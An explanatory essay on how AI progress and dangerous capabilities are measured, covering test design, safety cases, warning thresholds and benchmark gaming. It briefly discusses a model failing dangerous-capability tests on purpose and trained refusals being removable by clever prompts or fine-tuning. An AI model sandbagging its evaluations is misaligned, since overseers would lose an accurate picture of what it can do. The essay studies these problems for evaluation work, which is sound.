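Extending the trend to a final goal still requires somebody to choose the goal's position on the scale and the shape of the curve that leads there. METR cites a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project in which one poorly known number, how quickly successive doublings get easier, can move the predicted arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050. The end point is even less clear for perplexity. Text is partly unpredictable, so loss can't fall to zero, and nobody knows how low it can go or what a model at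 that level could do.

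## What makes an evaluation fit for tracking, for warning or for certification

Researchers listed the qualities of a good AI test long before METR plotted its first time horizon. They wrote most of the early lists for contests and wanted tests that would advance AI. A test that measures AI progress needs some of the same qualities and some different ones.

### Three lists written to encourage research

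In 2005 the computer scientist Paul Cohen called the Turing test a goal, not a test. He compared failing it to failing a job interview, where the candidate gets a rejection letter but doesn't learn what to do better next time. He wanted a graduated series of challenges, each slightly out of reach, with specific feedback after every attempt. His model was robot football, whose organisers aim to beat the human world champions within fifty years and make the rules a little harder each year. That year, for example, they removed the special lighting over the pitches.

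Cohen also preferred a system that does everything badly to one that does a single thing well. He considered a program that plays chess brilliantly a past achievement, while one that plays any two-person strategy game poorly would be a good start. He proposed, among other challenges, writing a five-page report on any subject. The development of language models supports his preference. They could write mediocre text about almost anything before they could write an excellent report about one thing, so a test with broad coverage would probably have shown their progress earlier.

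Two more lists appeared in a 2016 magazine issue on successors to the Turing test. Marcus, Rossi and Veloso (2016), in *Beyond the Turing Test*, introduced the issue and hoped for a whole suite of tests, because intelligence has many dimensions and no single test could measure it definitively. Stuart Shieber, the critic of the Loebner Prize, contributed five principles for prizes, which Cohn summarises:

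- **Occasionality:** judges give the award only when an entry deserves it.
- **Flexibility:** they apply the spirit of the rules, not the letter.
- **Transparency:** the public can inspect and replicate the result.
- **Absoluteness:** a winner has to meet a fixed standard, and beating the other entrants is not enough.
- **Reasonableness:** the goal lies beyond the state of the art, but not impossibly far beyond it.

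Loebner's annual award broke the principle of occasionality. In *Why a Loebner Prize* he also rejected absoluteness, because he wanted contestants to compete with one another, not with "someone's idea of the perfect program". The full Turing test breaks the last principle. Science (2015) quotes Shieber comparing an over-ambitious contest to a prize for space flight in da Vinci's time. Shieber concluded that no prize for general AI could satisfy all five principles in the short term. He also wanted numerical targets to have "headroom", meaning that any system reaching the target really performs at human level. A speech recogniser can score within a few points of people on a test and still fail to understand speech in arbitrary settings.

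*I-athlon* (Adams, Banavar and Campbell, 2016) proposes a test modelled on the Olympic decathlon. A system would enter many events, such as planning, translation and understanding video, and its total would matter more than any single result. Each event would require several abilities, because otherwise a contestant could connect narrow programs to a switch that picks the right one for each event. Software would generate new tests every time and score them on five levels. Four levels would be based on the results of people who took the same tests, and the fifth would mark performance clearly above the best human level.

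Cohen's list and the I-athlon both require broad tests with clear criteria, and Cohen and Shieber both want goals just out of reach. The lists differ on human judgement. Shieber's flexibility criterion requires judges who can reject a trick that follows the letter of the rules. Adams and colleagues want as few people as possible involved in scoring, because human judges had rewarded deception. Both worries are reasonable, since software can't recognise a trick that nobody anticipated, and the Loebner judges often missed tricks too.

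Some of this advice makes sense only for a contest. Cohen wanted low entry costs, popular appeal and shared technology, so that newcomers could start from last year's model. Nobody should want those features in a test of breaking into networks. Cohen also held that a test nobody can pass provides no information, which is roughly right for people trying to advance AI. But for people worried about a dangerous ability, a model's failure is useful information, and a test that every current model fails may be the right one to have ready.

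Making the rules harder every year also keeps scores below the maximum, but scores from different years are then no longer comparable. A robot football team that scores fewer goals than last year may have improved. The organisers could find out by running last year's robots under this year's rules, so it is worth keeping old systems in working order.

### Five properties of a progress metric

Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test score supports claims about what the test is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% came with evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

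Evidence that a test is valid usually comes from the systems that existed when it was written, but a progress metric has to stay valid as systems change. The cases from the Loebner Prize to perplexity suggest five properties that help a metric do this.

Gaining the ability should be the cheapest way to raise the score. An evaluator can test this by paying somebody to raise the score another way and comparing the costs. Jones and Bergen in effect did this for the Turing test when they added a few paragraphs of persona instructions and GPT-4.5's win rate rose by 37 points. A simpler check is to change something irrelevant, such as the format of the answers, and see whether the score changes. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format agreed more closely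 than benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same thing. Rankings on BBQ-accuracy, a test of social bias, resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests. BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias benchmark that companies report, so a company could seem to have reduced bias when it had only trained a model to reason better.

Current systems' scores should also be spread out between the floor and the ceiling. Desai and colleagues use a standard model from educational testing, in which a system's chance of passing an item is p = 1/(1 + e^(d − a)), where a is the system's ability and d is the item's difficulty. In this model, the information an item gives about ability is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a well-matched item that the system passes half the time and 0.0099 for one that it passes 1% of the time. An evaluator therefore needs about 25 of the very hard items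 to learn as much as from one well-matched item. An evaluator can check the spread by running two systems that clearly differ in ability and seeing whether the gap between their scores is larger than luck would produce. If each system takes 100 well-matched items and the results are independent, a gap of less than about 14 points could be luck.

The items should be new to both the system and its developers. Bean and colleagues explain that contamination is likely even if developers act in good faith. When a benchmark is popular, developers keep the techniques that raise scores on it, and over the years their methods come to fit that benchmark. Researchers can check for this by writing new items of the same kind. When they did so for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, models scored significantly lower on the new questions. Researchers also have to confirm that the new items are no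 harder than the old ones, for example by giving both sets to people.

Gains should carry over to tasks outside the test. Cohn describes a related idea from the AI pioneer John McCarthy, "elaboration tolerance", which means that if the challenge changes slightly, a good system should need only slight changes too. Bean and colleagues give an example of a gain that might not carry over. Students take AIME, a mathematics exam, without calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and a model's success there doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers. To test for this, evaluators can choose other tasks in advance, keep them from the developers, and check whether systems that gained on the metric also gained on those tasks.

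Desai and colleagues have indirect evidence on this. Benchmarks of different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often ranked models about as similarly as two benchmarks of the same ability did. That is good enough for tracking general ability, but it gives little support to claims about reasoning in particular. Safety benchmarks were worse, because two tests of the same concept often agreed only weakly. A correlation across models also doesn't prove that training for one test improves results on another, since bigger models tend to be better at most things.

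The remaining property is that somebody keeps checking the scores against real outcomes. Translation researchers do this every year with human raters, and METR has run such a check for a set of programming problems.

For tracking, the cases compare like this:

| Measure | Points come from ability | Scores spread out | Fresh items | Gains carry over | Checked against outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
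| Loebner Prize ranking | No | No, ranks only | Yes | No | No |
| Turing test win rate | No | Poorly | Yes | No | No |
| Winograd schemas | For models not trained on them | 2018–2019 | No | For general models | No |
| BLEU | While output was poor | While output was poor | If the texts are new | Mostly | Yes, every year |
| Steps on The Last Ones | Mostly | Until April 2026 | No | Unclear | No |
| Accepted AI papers | No | Poorly | Yes | Unclear | Rarely |
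| Lines of merged code | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Rarely |
| Anthropic's rate criterion | Depends on the index | Yes | Depends on the index | Partly | Partly |
| Time horizon | Mostly | Up to the longest tasks | Partly | Mainly within software | Partly |
| Perplexity | Unless it becomes a target | Yes | If the text is new | Less since reinforcement learning | Against benchmarks |

No measure has all five properties, and several have lost one even though the test stayed the same. BLEU, which counts matching words in translations, is the only one in the table that researchers have compared with human judgement year after year. It was crude and got worse as translation improved, but the comparisons allowed researchers to notice this and recommend a replacement. Freshness helps little without the other properties. For example, interrogators in a Turing test ask new questions every time, but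 the win rate is still a poor measure of progress.

### Three rules for the same ten attempts

Tracking, certification and ruling out danger can all use the same test, but each has to avoid a different error. Suppose evaluators give a model ten attempts at a task. A model that has the ability succeeds 30% of the time, and a model without it gets there by luck 2% of the time. The evaluators can conclude that the model has the ability after one success, or they can wait for three:

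| Rule | Chance of missing a capable model | Chance of passing an incapable one |
|---|---|---|
| One success is enough | 3% | 18% |
| Three successes needed | 38% | 0.1% |

A certifier has to avoid false passes and should require three successes. For someone trying to rule out a danger, one success should count, because the priority is to avoid false failures, and a false alarm for 18% of harmless models may be acceptable. Neither rule is useful for tracking. A model that improves from 30% to 40% goes from three successes to four on average, and luck alone often moves the count by more than that. Tracking needs more attempts or more items to detect such small improvements.

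Passing the full Turing test would be strong evidence of intelligence, but failing it is only weak evidence against. The usual tests for dangerous knowledge have the opposite asymmetry, since failing them is stronger evidence than passing. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, takes the philosophical objections to Turing's test seriously, yet still describes an overwhelming sense that only "orneriness" would make people deny intelligence to a machine that passed the full test.

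With biology tests, failure is the informative result. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, an essay from 2024, imagines the head of an AI company who wants to know whether a model could teach a layperson to make a biological weapon. The tests progress from answering hard questions about virology to diagnosing what went wrong in a laboratory procedure to mentoring a beginner in a real laboratory. A model that fails is probably safe, but if it passes, a sceptic can fairly reply that making a weapon is harder than that, and the company moves on to a harder test. By the time models pass every test, there may be none left that would persuade anybody to take a major step such as locking down the model.

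The essay's remedy is to design the most convincing test first and work backwards. In a randomised trial, non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. Each would get $50,000 and perhaps three months. If the group with AI did much better, it would be hard to deny that the model was dangerous. If both groups often succeeded, the danger would be real, but restricting AI models would not remove it.

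Even this trial could produce a false failure, because a model that can't help a complete beginner might still help the many people who already have laboratory training and lack only the knowledge. One reader, who had learned to use a pipette as a high-school intern, thought that the need for practical skill offered very little protection.

A developer therefore needs an easy test that rules out the danger if a model fails it, and a hard test that would justify drastic action if a model passes it. A model that passes the easy test but fails the hard one could be five months or five years from posing the danger, and only a progress metric can help the developer tell which.

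### Inability arguments in safety cases

Developers can use the results of rule-out evaluations in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk from a system is acceptable. The nuclear and aviation industries also use safety cases. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues explain the simplest kind, the inability argument, in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). An inability argument claims that a system can't cause the harm in question even without safeguards. They wrote that developers at the time largely relied on such arguments, whether or not they spelled them out.

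*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the standard structure as six premises:

1. A red team, whose members play the part of attackers, has found the ways in which people or the AI could cause unacceptable harm if nobody restricted the system.
2. The team has designed proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that can't do them can't do the harmful things either.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after developers have fine-tuned it to do them.
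4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out any ability that the system has.
5. The system will go on failing for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or people modify it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding harmful strategies to compete with the system and its users.

The argument needs all six premises to be true. If each had a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, the argument would have a 74% chance of being sound. If even one premise is false, the system hasn't been shown to be safe, though it may still be.

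Goemans and colleagues apply this to hacking. They start with the easiest way to do harm, because a model that can't help with that probably can't help with anything harder. In their example, a technically minded non-expert uses AI to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The proxy tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which players hunt for a piece of hidden text in vulnerable software. The developer then has to show that non-experts with the model do worse than a "cybersecurity apprentice". The template also includes "defeaters", which state how each claim could be wrong. Nobody can list kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so the developer has to rely on monitoring after release to catch them. Monitoring protects poorly against misuse of an open model, because the developer can't take back the copies.

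False failures mostly happen when evaluators don't bring out a model's full ability. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* cites a set of tests on which Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, raised the score from 2% to 71% by moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 Turbo and adding better tools. Anyone who had used the 2% score to rule out the ability would have been wrong within one generation of models. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* argues that companies should train versions specifically for the dangerous task and test those. Only OpenAI had committed to this, and there was little evidence that it had followed through. Training on examples of success should also make it harder for a model to fail on purpose.

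According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), safety cases also often rest on the premise that evaluators will see precursor abilities before the dangerous ones appear. Hacking tests give mixed evidence for this. Models completed smaller attacks before any solved Zero Energy, but their early scores on Cooling Tower gave almost no sign that a model would soon complete it.

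In cybersecurity, the inability argument no longer works for the strongest models. The Astra models can take over the hardened Zero Energy network, so it is very hard to argue that they couldn't help an attacker. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quotes Buck Shlegeris, an evaluations researcher, predicting that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Developers then have to argue that safeguards prevent a capable model from doing harm, and evaluators have to avoid a different error, passing weak safeguards.

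A model's trained refusals are safeguards, and evaluators should test them as safeguards. Under the 2024 definition, a claim of inability has to hold with every restriction removed. A model that refuses to explain an attack may still be able to explain it, and a clever prompt or further training can remove the refusal. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) nevertheless classes trained refusals among the arguments about limited capability. Developers may be tempted to loosen the inability argument in this way so that they can keep using it.

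### Where to put a warning line

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) breaks an inability argument into capability red lines, each with evidence that the system has not crossed it. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Painter, describes the common view that evaluations should set thresholds that trigger protective measures. Those measures take time, so it is too late to start preparing once a system crosses a red line. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* therefore recommends a safety buffer, partly to give some months of warning and partly in case the company has underestimated the model.

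The faster the ability grows, the larger the buffer has to be. If the ability doubles every T months, and testing and response together take L months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/T) before the safeguards are ready. If it doubles every four months and testing and response take five, that factor is 2^1.25, or about 2.4. So the warning line must be below 1/2.4, or 42%, of the dangerous level. If evaluators think a model with a 40-hour time horizon in hacking would be dangerous, they need to act when a model reaches about 17 hours.

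Less convenient assumptions push the line down quickly:

| Assumption | Warning line, as a share of the dangerous level |
|---|---|
| Ability doubles every four months, five months to test and respond | 42% |
| It doubles every three months instead | 31% |
| The company tests only every three months, so up to eight months pass | 25% |
| The model's true ability is 1.5 times the measured one | 28% |
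| All three complications together | 10% |

This calculation works only on a scale where doubling the score means doubling the ability, such as hours. A 40% success rate doesn't mean half the ability of an 80% success rate. The calculation also assumes smooth growth, but companies release models one at a time. If each new model has three times the ability of the last, one model can be at 40% of the dangerous level, just under the line, and the next at 120%. Testing during training would help, and so would forecasting the next model's ability.

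The dangerous level is usually a guess. If the guess is too high by a factor of two, the company loses one doubling, which is four of its five months. This is a good reason to err on the low side. When ability grows this quickly, moving the line from 42% to 25% starts the precautions only three months earlier. If ability doubled every two years, the same change would start them a year and a half earlier, and the company would have a much better case for waiting.

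### A scale made of mathematics problems

A warning line needs a graded scale, but many of the most convincing tests have only two results. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about as clear a final criterion as there is. It would have been useless as a progress metric, because every attempt since 1859 failed until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it with the company's AI, Claude.

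A large collection of such problems can show gradual progress, even though each problem gives only a pass or a fail. The problems vary in difficulty, so the number solved can rise a little at a time, as a time horizon does when a model starts to pass slightly longer tasks. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) took the 100 open problems that mathematics papers mention most often and counted 32 that had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. The record for a whole year had been four, so the pace was about sixteen times the previous best.

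The count does well on the properties that most of the earlier measures lacked. The only way to gain a point is to solve a problem. The problems are fresh, since nobody knew the answers, and a computer can check many of the proofs. Ranking the problems by mentions also prevents people from choosing ones that AI finds easy. djbinder found no evidence that AI gains most of its points from counterexamples, which may need more searching than insight. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

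The count can show a sixteenfold change but not a 20% one. If problems are solved at random times at an average of 32 per half-year, anywhere from about 21 to 43 in a given half-year would be unremarkable. At the same pace, the other 68 problems would be solved in about 13 months, and the count could then rise no further. If the remaining problems are the hardest, the count will rise more slowly even while AI keeps improving. Unlike an ordinary test item, each problem works only once. A 2027 model can be trained on the solutions, so nobody can use the same list to compare it with the models of 2026.

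A count of solved problems also needs a fixed denominator. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October. The results covered 372 of about 4,000 problems given to its model, or 9%, whereas an earlier announcement had reported a rate of 45%. The drop more likely reflects a different set of problems than a loss of four-fifths of the model's ability. The numerator needs care too, because OpenAI counted only 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

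On other lists, record-keeping can make the count of solved problems misleading. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. A number of these had been solved years earlier, so part of the rise came from better searching of old papers. Bloom also kept adding problems, which changes the denominator of the fraction solved.

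Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* notes that scattered successes are hard to interpret when nobody knows how significant a problem is or how hard people had tried to solve it. To avoid these difficulties, Epoch AI built a list of open problems that mathematicians have sorted into tiers by significance, as *About FrontierMath* describes. In August 2026, a discussion at Understanding AI described it as the benchmark with the clearest denominator, with 3 of 50 problems solved, mostly less interesting ones. The tiers help measure both early progress, on the easier problems, and later progress, on the hardest.

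Irregular's collection of attacks on real products already does something similar for hacking. Such a scale takes more work to build for a dangerous ability, because evaluators have to prepare most of the tasks themselves and keep them secret, whereas mathematicians had already supplied the open problems.

### Whether every published metric gets gamed

Goodhart's law suggests that this care is wasted. Once people publish a metric and companies compete on it, somebody will find an easier way to raise it, and the properties in the table will fail one after another. Plenty of historical evidence supports this objection.

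Evaluators can publish the method but keep the items private or replace them every time. Bean and colleagues recommend a held-out set, and Adams and colleagues would generate new tests and reuse an old one only to repeat or validate a result. This stops people from memorising answers, but a company can still train on thousands of similar tasks, and outsiders can't check private items for mistakes.

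Another answer is that gaming does no harm if it requires the ability being tested. A company that trains a model for months to solve open mathematics problems ends up with a model that can solve them. Adams and colleagues make a similar argument about the distorted words that websites use to keep out automated programs: each time a program learned to read them, they say, AI had advanced. That is true of reading distorted words, but only a test on other tasks can show whether the advance extends further.

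Evaluators can also measure how much of a gain comes from gaming. Suppose a model's score on a public test rises from 60 to 80 in a year, while its score on a private test of the same kind rises from 58 to 62. Then about 4 of the 20 points reflect real improvement. The public test is still useful as long as someone keeps running the private one and replaces the public one when the gap gets too wide. Even a metric that will eventually fail can be worth having. BLEU helped translation researchers for many years before they needed to replace it.

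These answers all assume that companies want high scores. On a dangerous-capability evaluation, a company may prefer a low score. Fresh and private questions then give much less protection, because a model can fail a question it has never seen as easily as one it has. The remedy is to let independent evaluators fine-tune the model and try to make it succeed.
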